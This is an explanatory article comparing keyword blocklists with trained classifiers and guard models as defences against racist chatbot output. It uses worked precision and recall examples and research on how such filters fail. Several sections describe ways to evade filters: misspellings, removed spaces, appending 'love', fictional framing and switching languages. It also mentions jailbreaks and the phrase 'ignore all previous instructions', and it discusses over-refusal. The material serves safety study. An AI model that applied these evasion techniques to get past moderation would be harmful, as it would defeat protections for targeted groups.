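# Word lists and classifiers as safeguards against racist and harmful content in language models

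## Two ways to stop a chatbot producing racist content

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue any text it receives. Some of that text is racist, and some users try to make chatbots produce racist content, so any company that offers a chatbot has to choose a way to keep it out of the replies.

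The simplest safeguard is a word list, also called a keyword filter or blocklist, which triggers a block or a refusal when any of a fixed set of words or phrases appears. The alternative is an understanding-based safeguard, which aims to respond to the meaning and purpose of a message instead of its wording. Examples include a model that has learned to decline racist requests and a separate program that scores each message for hatefulness. Testing is needed to tell whether such a system responds to meaning or has merely learned a longer and subtler list of suspicious words.

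Microsoft made the problem famous in March 2016 when it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with users, on Twitter. In less than a day Tay was producing racist, sexist and antisemitic posts. Schlesinger, O’Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let’s Talk About Race*, report that other Twitter chatbot developers were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used a word list, which developers regarded as the default protection. The three researchers themselves thought a list would have been a partial solution at best.

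### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation, a few hundred times for a typical reply. Anything the model has learned about racism is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no step in this procedure consults a list of rules.

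The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training a language model. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of text, including hateful text. Post-training then narrows the model's behaviour. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Some developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for this.

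A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's message, so a few sentences there can change every reply. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic comments. xAI blamed particular lines in the instructions, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025). One line was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, which is a poor instruction when that post may be bigoted. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update had restored these outdated lines by mistake, and they were live for 16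 hours.

Musk emphasised a different cause. In a post quoted by CBS News, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to please and be manipulated". A manipulation attempt, which many writers call a jailbreak, is a message or conversation designed to make a model produce what it would otherwise refuse. The two accounts of Grok are compatible, but the first calls for editing the bad instructions and the second for defending the model against users who try to manipulate it.

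### Where a safeguard can act

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short speech arguing that people from a certain country are criminals by nature. The request is polite and contains no slur. A safeguard could stop the speech at five points.

Developers can first act months before a user types anything, by removing racist text from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some of the difficulties, including cultural bias in moderation and the need to judge whether a passage is harmful from its context. A speech that serves as evidence in a historical archive is propaganda when it appears on an extremist forum. Tay was very vulnerable to racist text in its data because its database kept growing with whatever users said to it.

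The company can check the request before the model sees it. A word list would find nothing to match. A classifier, which is a trained model that reads text and returns a score or a label such as hateful or not hateful, might do better. The company acts when the score passes a chosen threshold. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model, trained or instructed to check another model's inputs and outputs. The company does not have to block a message that the classifier flags. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that run alongside conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. If one of them detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply.

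If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. Safety training has succeeded when a refusal is the most likely continuation of the request's particular sequence of tokens. The same training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a teacher who asks for help explaining why the born-criminal idea is false may get an apology instead of an answer.

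Checking the output has an advantage over checking the input, because the check can examine the reply itself and doesn't have to predict it from the request. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which puts its remedy at this stage. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, so it has some chance of distinguishing a propaganda speech from a history lesson that quotes one. A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers used to compute each next token, instead of the text. A United Nations University blog post points out that software normally uses these numbers once and discards them, and that a probe can check them for harmful content without a separate AI classifier.

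Last, the company can act against the account. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may send warnings or, in severe cases, terminate the account. This is the only one of the five points where the company responds to a person's conduct over time instead of a piece of text.

Companies usually combine several of these. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. If the input check, the model's training and the output check have all learned to react mainly to slurs, they share a hole, and the polite request for a speech about born criminals passes through all three.

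This route also assumes that a company is running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it with no checks and no account to lose. Safety training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it, but further training can remove it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, similarly says that such retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls that a platform applies from outside can persist.

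### Racist content and the texts that resemble it

Word lists are built to catch slurs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classes slurs as pejorative language, which it defines as derogatory language that targets and denigrates a social group. It separates this from hate speech, which attacks or threatens a group or incites hatred or violence against it. The two categories overlap, but slurs and threats can each appear without the other.

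Stereotypes stated as fact can be calm in tone. The speech about born criminals is one example, and the survey's example is the linking of "Muslim" to "terrorist". The claim in such a sentence is racist, even though every word may appear in newspapers daily.

Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or openly hostile words. It often uses dog-whistles, phrases that sound ordinary to outsiders but carry a hostile meaning for those who know the code. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, separately lists identity words, dog-whistles and slurs. Its lists for Hispanic people contain 15 identity words, 175 slurs and 24 dog-whistles, including "secure the border" and "cartel". The dog-whistles for Asian people include "model minority" and "high iq". A filter that ignored these phrases would miss their coded uses, but blocking them would also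 block much of the news about immigration and education.

A model can treat people unequally without using hostile language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses the term covert racism for a model that speaks well of African Americans when someone names the group, but judges a person harshly when features of African American English are the only hint of that person's race. For example, two users might ask the same question about careers, one of them in that dialect, and get suggestions that differ in ambition. Both replies could be courteous. The racism is only in the difference between them, so a safeguard that checks one message or one reply at a time can't detect it.

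Plenty of harmless text looks racist. Schlesinger and colleagues use "race-talk" for everything people say about race, including history, dialect and cultural conversation, and treat racist talk as a subset of it. A novelist may quote a bigot, a student may ask what a segregation-era poster said, and a victim of abuse may repeat a stranger's slur when reporting it. Members of a group may also reclaim a slur. Schlesinger and colleagues cite Gloria Naylor, whose essay "The Meanings of a Word" describes how the people in her grandmother's living room took a degrading word and made it stand for the complex human beings they knew themselves to be.

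Counter-speech, which answers a racist claim instead of suppressing it, poses the same difficulty when a filter checks the chatbot's output. A researcher writing in The Conversation in 2022 gave two systems the claim that Black people are inferior to white people. An experimental one, AutoCounterspeech, replied that there is no evidence for it. Meta's BlenderBot 3 said it did not know about that and asked what the user did to relax. The first reply is better, but it is more likely to trigger a crude filter because it has to restate the racist claim in order to deny it. The researcher objected that the evasive reply leaves the racism unchallenged, and on that view a chatbot can fail even when its own output contains nothing racist.

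### Counting the mistakes

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that it flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 messages are racist, and a classifier catches 80 of them but also flags one in every hundred harmless messages.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 racist messages | 80 correct | 20 false negatives |
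| 9,900 harmless messages | 99 false positives | 9,801 correct |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the safeguard flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but more than half of the messages it flags are harmless because harmless messages are so much more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were racist, the same classifier would flag 8 of them along with about 100 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 7%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common racist messages were in the test.

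Raising the threshold generally blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more racist ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that moderation filters often give up recall for precision in this way. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which mistake is worse. Schlesinger and colleagues quote the creator of a public word list for Twitter chatbots, who was willing to block the word "Pakistan" to avoid false negatives. They object that this makes an entire country and its diaspora invisible.

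### The proposal in three parts

The case for going beyond word lists is often part of a larger proposal, which in its strongest form has three parts. First, the model should understand why racist content is harmful, because racism is a matter of what a text means and does. The model could then decline a polite request for a speech about born criminals and still help a historian analyse a real one. Second, because some users will try to argue or trick the model out of its judgement, a separate classifier that is outside the conversation and harder to manipulate should watch for such attempts. Third, because a user with unlimited tries will eventually find a wording that defeats both, the system should warn users whom the classifier catches and remove those who persist.

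"Grasp" needs a testable definition. A reasonable one is that the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes, and changes when the same words serve a different purpose.

The proposal as a whole has no known single author. Its demand for understanding is closest to the position of Schlesinger and colleagues, who wrote directly about race. They argued that chatbots must "do more than simply cut out words" and handle topics like race, power and injustice well. They wanted chatbots to be able to take part in such conversations, not only to refuse correctly. Rebecca Gorman was an early advocate of the separate classifier. Aligned AI's *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* set out her idea in December 2022. A second language model, playing a suspicious safety engineer, would examine each prompt and return an error message if it classified the prompt as unsafe to pass on. The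 examples concerned burglary, drugs, tax fraud and rogue AI, not racism.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considers how a company might stop customers from using a model to build biological weapons. Several monitoring models would look for dangerous questions and manipulation attempts, and human experts would review the most suspicious queries. Anyone they caught doing either would permanently lose access. The proposal has no warning stage, which matches the practice Anthropic describes.

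Redwood Research argues that monitors can miss most harmful queries and still catch a user who needs to make many of them. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 queries and that the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the scheme fails against a user who can consistently get past the monitors.

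The odds look much worse for racist content, because a user who wants a hateful paragraph to post online may need only one successful query. Monitors that catch 5% of queries would miss it 19 times out of 20. Removal could still limit what a persistent user produces over months, but the model and the classifier would have to work the first time to prevent that single reply.

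## How word lists work and why they are easy to get round

Word-list software tidies the text of a message, splits it into words and compares each word with the list. It acts on any match, regardless of what the message means.

The examples here use an invented slur. Suppose that "skerrel" is the everyday word for a small fishing net, and that bigots have turned it into an insult for a people called the Velmari. A chatbot company puts "skerrel" on its word list, and a user types "Get that SKERREL out of here!"

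### From message to match

The tidying step, which programmers call normalising, is necessary because a computer treats "SKERREL" and "skerrel" as different strings of characters. The software converts capitals to lower case and usually strips punctuation and accents. Heavier normalising exposes more disguised words, but it also merges different words. Removing accents, for example, turns "résumé" into "resume".

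The software then splits the text into words. In English it can cut at the spaces, which here gives "get", "that", "skerrel", "out", "of" and "here". Chinese and Thai writers do not put spaces between words, so software for those languages has to work out the boundaries and sometimes gets them wrong.

With exact matching, a word triggers the list only if it is identical to an entry. "Skerrel" matches but "skerrels" does not, unless the company adds the plural or strips word endings beforehand. Pattern matching is looser. A pattern might cover "skerrel" with any ending, or the same seven letters anywhere in a word. It catches plurals and compounds, but also harmless words that contain those letters. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, mention a man who could not use his own surname online because it contained a word the platform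 treated as offensive.

The company decides what happens after a match. It can mask the word, block the message or pass it to a person for review. Many popular chatbots return a standard refusal when a filter blocks something, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety. Developers who run a list over training data usually delete the text that contains the match.

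### Ten messages and one slur

In *Approaches to Classifying Online Text as "Hate Speech"*, Murel (2022) describes keyword searching as the most straightforward way to detect hate speech and names two of its worst disadvantages. One is synonymy, where many words share a meaning, so hateful text passes if its writer picks a word that is not on the list. The other is polysemy, where one word has several meanings, so the list blocks people who use a listed word innocently. Both problems appear in the following ten messages.

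| | Message | Contains "skerrel"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Every skerrel should leave the country. | Yes |
| Hateful | Tell me a joke about a lazy skerrel. | Yes |
| Hateful | No skerel will ever live on my street. | No, misspelt |
| Hateful | Explain why the Velmari are born thieves. | No |
| Hateful | This town was lovely until the net people came. | No |
| Harmless | A man on the bus called me a skerrel. Can I report him? | Yes |
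| Harmless | How do I mend a skerrel? | Yes |
| Harmless | When did the Velmari settle on the coast? | No |
| Harmless | Why do people think the Velmari steal? Is there any evidence? | No |
| Harmless | Which size of net do I need for herring? | No |

The list blocks four messages, two of them hateful, so its precision is 50%. It blocks two of the five hateful messages, so its recall is 40%. The two harmless messages it blocks come from a victim of abuse and someone with a torn net.

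The obvious remedy is for the company to add entries that catch the messages the list missed. The next table shows the effect of adding them one at a time.

| Entries on the list | Hateful blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skerrel | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| + skerel | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| + Velmari | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| + net | 5 | 5 | 5/10 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% |

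Adding the misspelling catches more hate without blocking any harmless messages, because none in the set contains it. Adding the name of the people catches one more hateful message but also blocks a history question and a question from someone who doubts the stereotype. Adding "net" brings recall to 100%, but only by blocking every message in the set. Precision stays at 50% only because half of these messages are hateful, and it would be 1% if one in a hundred were.

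Real lists show the same trade-off. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) used word filters on a harmless task, sorting reviews of a navigation app by the kind of explanation users wanted. A narrow filter had a precision of 67% and a recall of 23%. A filter with more words raised recall to 41% but lowered precision to 51%.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) directly measured the precision of a hate speech word list in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They took the list from Hatebase, a site that collects terms internet users identify as hate speech, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing those terms. At least three people labelled each tweet. The majority judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech. Another 76% were offensive but not hateful, including some that quoted rap lyrics, and about a sixth were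 neither. Some of the innocuous tweets were in the sample only because they contained "bird" or "charlie".

About four in five tweets that matched this list were offensive or worse, so it would be fairly accurate for a company that wanted to block all offensive language. Only about one in 20 was hate speech. The study could not measure the list's recall, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that their human labellers had skimmed for bad words. One tweet that quoted a racist team name in order to object to it was labelled as hate speech.

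### Why added entries leave most variants uncovered

A writer can keep a hateful meaning but change the wording by respelling a word, substituting an innocent one, using a coded term, paraphrasing or switching to another language. None of this takes technical skill. *Stronger Together* (2025) discusses algospeak, the vocabulary that people invent to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". It argues that linguists can trace such words through the ordinary processes of word formation. Maintaining a list therefore means keeping up with the normal creation of new words as well as deliberate evasion.

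Respelling alone produces too many variants to list by hand. If each of the seven letters in "skerrel" can take three forms that a reader would still recognise, the word has 3⁷, or 2,187, spellings. The original entry covers one of them, and a hundred more entries would leave over 2,000 uncovered. A normalising rule could reverse a fixed set of substitutions all at once, but Murel points out that normalising has to allow for every possible variation of a word, and people keep finding new ones.

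A very loose pattern would catch disguised words but would also flag many harmless ones. In Chinese, a writer can disguise a toxic word with characters that sound the same. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) tested a method that treated every sound-alike of a listed word as toxic. It missed little, but on one dataset its precision was 9.74%, so about nine in ten of its detections were mistakes. When a language model first checked the candidate words and discarded the harmless ones, a step that a plain word list lacks, precision rose to 90.41% and recall fell slightly.

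Spelling rules don't catch paraphrases. "Explain why the Velmari are born thieves" contains no word that a company could sensibly block. Switching to another language also gets round a list. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, collected six well-known lists with between 458 and 11,008 entries each. After removing duplicates, generic words and non-English entries, they had 749 words left. A hateful message in Spanish would probably match none of them.

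A determined user does not need to see a word list to get round it, because its contents are easy to guess. Aggarwal and Zesch asked three people to imagine that they wanted to spread hate past a filter, and to mark the words they would disguise in 100 hateful tweets. The three largely agreed on the words. The researchers then disguised at most one such word per post and tested twelve detection systems on posts from Twitter, Facebook and the social network Gab. This harmed detection almost as much as choosing the word by examining a detector's internal workings. The systems were trained classifiers, but the problem is worse for lists, because they consist of exactly the kind of word that people think to disguise.

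### The 2018 tests of early detectors

Early trained classifiers kept much of the weakness they were meant to avoid, as Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) showed in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers. Five worked on whole words and were trained on tweets variously labelled as hateful, racist or sexist. The other two worked on short sequences of characters and were trained on personal attacks on Wikipedia. All seven predate today's large language models.

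The researchers altered the hateful test messages automatically in six ways. Two changed the spelling, two changed the spacing between words, and two appended unrelated harmless words. Applying each to seven detectors made 42 tests. They scored the results with F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The one-word list in the ten-message example has an F1 of 0.44, compared with 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives the range of scores on hateful messages before and after three of the changes.

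| Change to the message | Five word-based detectors | Two character-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Typing errors | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Common words appended | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.50 |

Detection collapses in the third row because a word-based detector looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces any it cannot find with a marker for "unknown". Without spaces, the whole message becomes one unknown word. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a summary of the research, says that "if word recognition fails, so does everything else." A word list starts with the same lookup, so respelling words or changing the spacing also defeats exact matching. Adding friendly words does not defeat a list, because one listed word triggers it whatever the rest of the message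 says, but it can make a classifier that weighs all the words together miss the hateful ones.

Retraining the detectors on altered messages recovered much of the performance lost to misspellings and appended words, but it barely helped the word-based detectors when the spaces were missing. The character-based detectors were clearly more robust, although the comparison is not quite fair because they were tested on personal attacks from Wikipedia and the others on tweets.

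Gröndahl and colleagues then both removed the spaces and added one word, "love". All five word-based detectors scored 0.01 or less. They also tried this on Perspective, Google's commercial scorer of toxic comments, with nine insulting sentences, mostly about politics and climate change and none of them racist. Every score fell from at least 0.88 to below 0.40, Perspective's threshold for labelling a comment unlikely to be toxic. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. These results are for Perspective as it was in 2018, but they show that replacing a list with a trained model does not by itself make a safeguard respond to meaning.

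### What a word list removed from C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google researchers used to train the language model T5. To remove offensive language, including sexual and obscene text as well as hate, C4's creators discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

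Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this step to examine what it had removed. The list had cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the amount of text by about 21%, from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The average discarded document was therefore more than three times as long as the average one kept. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, and one occurrence was enough to remove the whole document.

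Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal, and some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage.

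The filter also removed some kinds of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets and US census data to estimate which dialect each document most resembled. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the model calls Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model may misjudge web pages that look nothing like tweets, but a nearly sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to noise. The difference probably arises partly because the list includes a reclaimed slur that many Black speakers use without hostility.

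Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text for training. They warn that a model trained on the remaining text will work poorly for the people whose writing the filter removed, although they did not train models to test this. How much text a filter removes depends heavily on its word list and on how much it deletes at each match. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a filter based on Hatebase removed less than 1% of the sentences in training data.

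### How hate vocabularies age

Even a word list that was accurate when it was released will go out of date, because bigots give everyday words a hateful sense. The harmless sense usually survives alongside it. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for English words that had changed in this way. They merged nine published lists into 21,263 entries and searched for words whose change they could trace between newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They kept 19, including "snowflake" and "curry", which are now also insults. A company that leaves such words off its list will miss the insults, but adding them also blocks ordinary conversation about weather or food.

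The 19 words that Franzese and colleagues found do not show how many words have changed in meaning. The researchers excluded very common words and used two AI models to pick candidates, and repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of them. All 19 words went from harmless to hateful, which the researchers attribute to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed abuse. Words also change in the other direction when the people they target reclaim them. If a reclaimed word stays on a list, the list starts to block the group it was meant to protect.

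Trained detectors also become less accurate over time. Ali and colleagues ran models from Davidson's 2017 project on newer social media posts, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts declined over the period for most of the models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the group, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

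That decline overstates the effect of changing language. One of the weakest models in the test seems to have labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only about 30% of the 2022 sample. When hateful posts become rarer, F1 on them falls even if a model's error rates stay the same. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63.

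A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem. The researchers used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one word in the first was replaced in the second with a recently coined term of the same meaning. A model should give both sentences the same verdict, but GPT-4o changed its verdict in about 9% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%.

Updating a list automatically is difficult. Ali and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. Their software started from known hateful words and proposed others that people used in the same way. The researchers then rejected 36% of the proposals by hand as harmless or irrelevant. They also had to clean the starting list, because Hatebase listed "India" as a slur. If they had kept it, the software would have proposed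 the names of other countries.

### The case for lists

Lists remain in use partly because looking up a few hundred words takes far less than a thousandth of a second and costs almost nothing, even for a service with millions of users. A classifier has to run a trained model on every message, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that such filters make a system more complex and may slow it down. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, includes keywords alongside classification models and manual spot checks as ways to filter training data.

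Anyone can also read a list and see why it blocked a message. Schlesinger and colleagues could object to a list that blocked "Pakistan" because the entry was there in plain text, and deleting that line would have fixed the problem. Finding and correcting the same prejudice in a trained classifier takes research. A list always gives the same result for the same text, and users can't override a match with role-play or clever arguments.

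These advantages matter most when the entries have no harmless use where the list operates. The web address of an extremist group's recruitment page is a good entry, since a chatbot has almost no reason to print it. A few unambiguous slurs may also be suitable if the list checks only the output of a bank's customer service chatbot. A customer could then quote the abuse in a complaint without being cut off, and the chatbot would have no need to repeat it. A chatbot for historians would need a different list or no list at all.

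Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their 25,000 tweets. They found that a few slurs were generally signs of hate speech, while others appeared just as readily in everyday conversation. They advise developers who must use a list to choose a small, precise one over a large one that catches more, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase as an example. A short list can remove the most blatant cases with little computation before a classifier examines the rest, but it would still let through the polite request to explain why the Velmari are born thieves.

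## Classifiers that judge a whole message

A classifier computes its score from the whole message, so it can flag a request to explain why the Velmari are born thieves even though no single word shows that the request is insulting. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples.

### From labelled examples to a score

Developers write a policy that defines harmful content, collect thousands of messages, and have people or other AI models label each one under that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on the labeled messages but not on the policy. The classifier has to infer the rules from what the harmful examples share and how they differ from the harmless ones. If every training example that contains "skerrel" is hateful, the easiest rule to learn is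 that "skerrel" means hate, and the classifier then acts like a word list, flagging any message that contains the word.

Developers try to prevent this with contrasting examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), on a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes generating safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb". This pair teaches a classifier that "make" is harmless, but not that "bomb" can be harmless too, and a word list could tell the two requests apart just as well. For a slur, a more useful pair would use the same word in an insult and in a victim's complaint. Choi, Kim and colleagues came closer to this for finance, medicine and law in *ExpGuard* (2026). They generated harmful requests about 2,646 technical terms, and harmless ones from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

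AI models now do much of the labelling. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, and several of Alibaba's own language models voted on those that had no label. On a human-labelled sample, the vote reached an F1 above 0.9. Choi and colleagues used models from three companies and kept an example only if at least two of them assigned it the same category of harm, which removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the borderline messages that a classifier will have to judge in use.

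To score a message, the classifier first converts the text into numbers. The word embeddings that Ali and colleagues used to update a list give each word one fixed series of numbers. A modern classifier instead computes a new series each time a word occurs, repeatedly mixing in information from the surrounding words. "Skerrel" therefore gets different numbers in "How do I mend a skerrel?" and "Every skerrel should leave the country", so the two messages can get different scores.

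In the simplest design, the classifier summarises the whole message as numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a constant:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum s can be any number. The logistic function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. During training, each harmful message with score p adds a penalty of −ln p, and each harmless one adds −ln(1 − p). A harmful message that scores 0.9 adds 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. The training software changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

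### Moving the threshold

The company then picks a threshold and decides what happens above it. These six messages have invented scores from an imaginary classifier.

| Message | Hateful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every skerrel should leave the country. | Yes | 0.97 |
| Explain why the Velmari are born thieves. | Yes | 0.81 |
| A man on the bus called me a skerrel. Can I report him? | No | 0.72 |
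| Why do people think the Velmari steal? Is there any evidence? | No | 0.46 |
| This town was lovely until the net people came. | Yes | 0.34 |
| How do I mend a skerrel? | No | 0.08 |

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
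| 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 catches another hateful message without flagging any more harmless ones. To catch the coded insult about "net people", the company has to lower the threshold to 0.30, which also flags the questions from the victim of abuse and the person who doubts the stereotype. No threshold gets all six messages right, because the coded insult scores lower than those two harmless questions. To rank them correctly, the company needs a better classifier, which usually means better training examples.

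A company can use more than one threshold. It might block messages that score above 0.90 and send those between 0.30 and 0.90 to a human reviewer, or let the chatbot answer them with extra instructions. A score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean that 80% of messages with that score are hateful, so the company should choose its thresholds by testing them on labelled messages from its own service.

### Small encoders

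An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers for other software to use instead of writing replies. In May 2026, the company Fastino Labs released GLiGuard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters (also called weights). Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues built it by further training an existing encoder on a public set of labelled prompts and replies (*GLiGuard*, 2026).

GLiGuard takes as input a list of questions with possible answers, followed by the text to check. The questions are whether the text is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 categories of harm apply, including one for hate and discrimination, and which of 11 manipulation strategies a prompt uses. GLiGuard scores every answer in a single pass. For the yes-or-no questions, it chooses the answer with the higher score. Several categories can apply at once, so each gets its own logistic score, with a threshold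 fixed at 0.5. Early versions gave overconfident scores, and the developers added a term to the training penalty to correct this.

GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. On the same graphics processor, it checked a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. Zaratiana and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard with a general-purpose research library, so software designed for fast serving might narrow the gap.

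GLiGuard was almost as accurate as much larger models, with an average F1 of 0.877 across five sets of prompts. Qwen3Guard scored 0.887, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, scored 0.825. These tests mix crime, violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, so the averages do not show how well any of the three detects racism.

GLiGuard's final verdict depends on how its answers are combined. By default, it labels a prompt unsafe if it answers "unsafe" to the safety question or detects any harm category. Each added question can flag more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, as a broader entry on a word list does. Compared with using the safety question alone, the default raised F1 by 0.043 on a set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it by 0.040 on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline cases. Adding the manipulation question as well increased the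 drop on OpenAI's set to 0.061.

Zaratiana and colleagues also read a selection of GLiGuard's mistakes. Many false positives contained a word that sounds threatening out of context, such as "charge" in a question about selling a newsletter. GLiGuard labelled "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination. It also flagged a request for marketing help that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, which is common in manipulation attempts.

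The harmful prompts that GLiGuard missed were often framed as fiction. One asked the model to play a renowned author writing a cyberpunk novel about a programmer who finds a security flaw. The researchers suggest that a long, elaborate story dilutes the signs of harm. Other missed prompts were harmful only in light of earlier messages, which GLiGuard does not receive. The examples in this review mostly concern crime and violence, but a user could use the same fictional framing to request a politician's speech about born criminals.

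Some of GLiGuard's apparent mistakes were labeling errors in the test. One benchmark labeled "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, so GLiGuard was marked wrong for flagging it. The researchers do not say how common such errors are, so their effect on GLiGuard's score is unknown.

### Guard models with fixed categories

A generative guard model writes its verdict as text, as a chatbot writes a reply. Meta introduced this design in 2023 with Llama Guard. The model receives instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and it outputs a short label such as "unsafe" with the category that applies. A company can still set a threshold by using the probability the model assigns to the token "unsafe" as a score.

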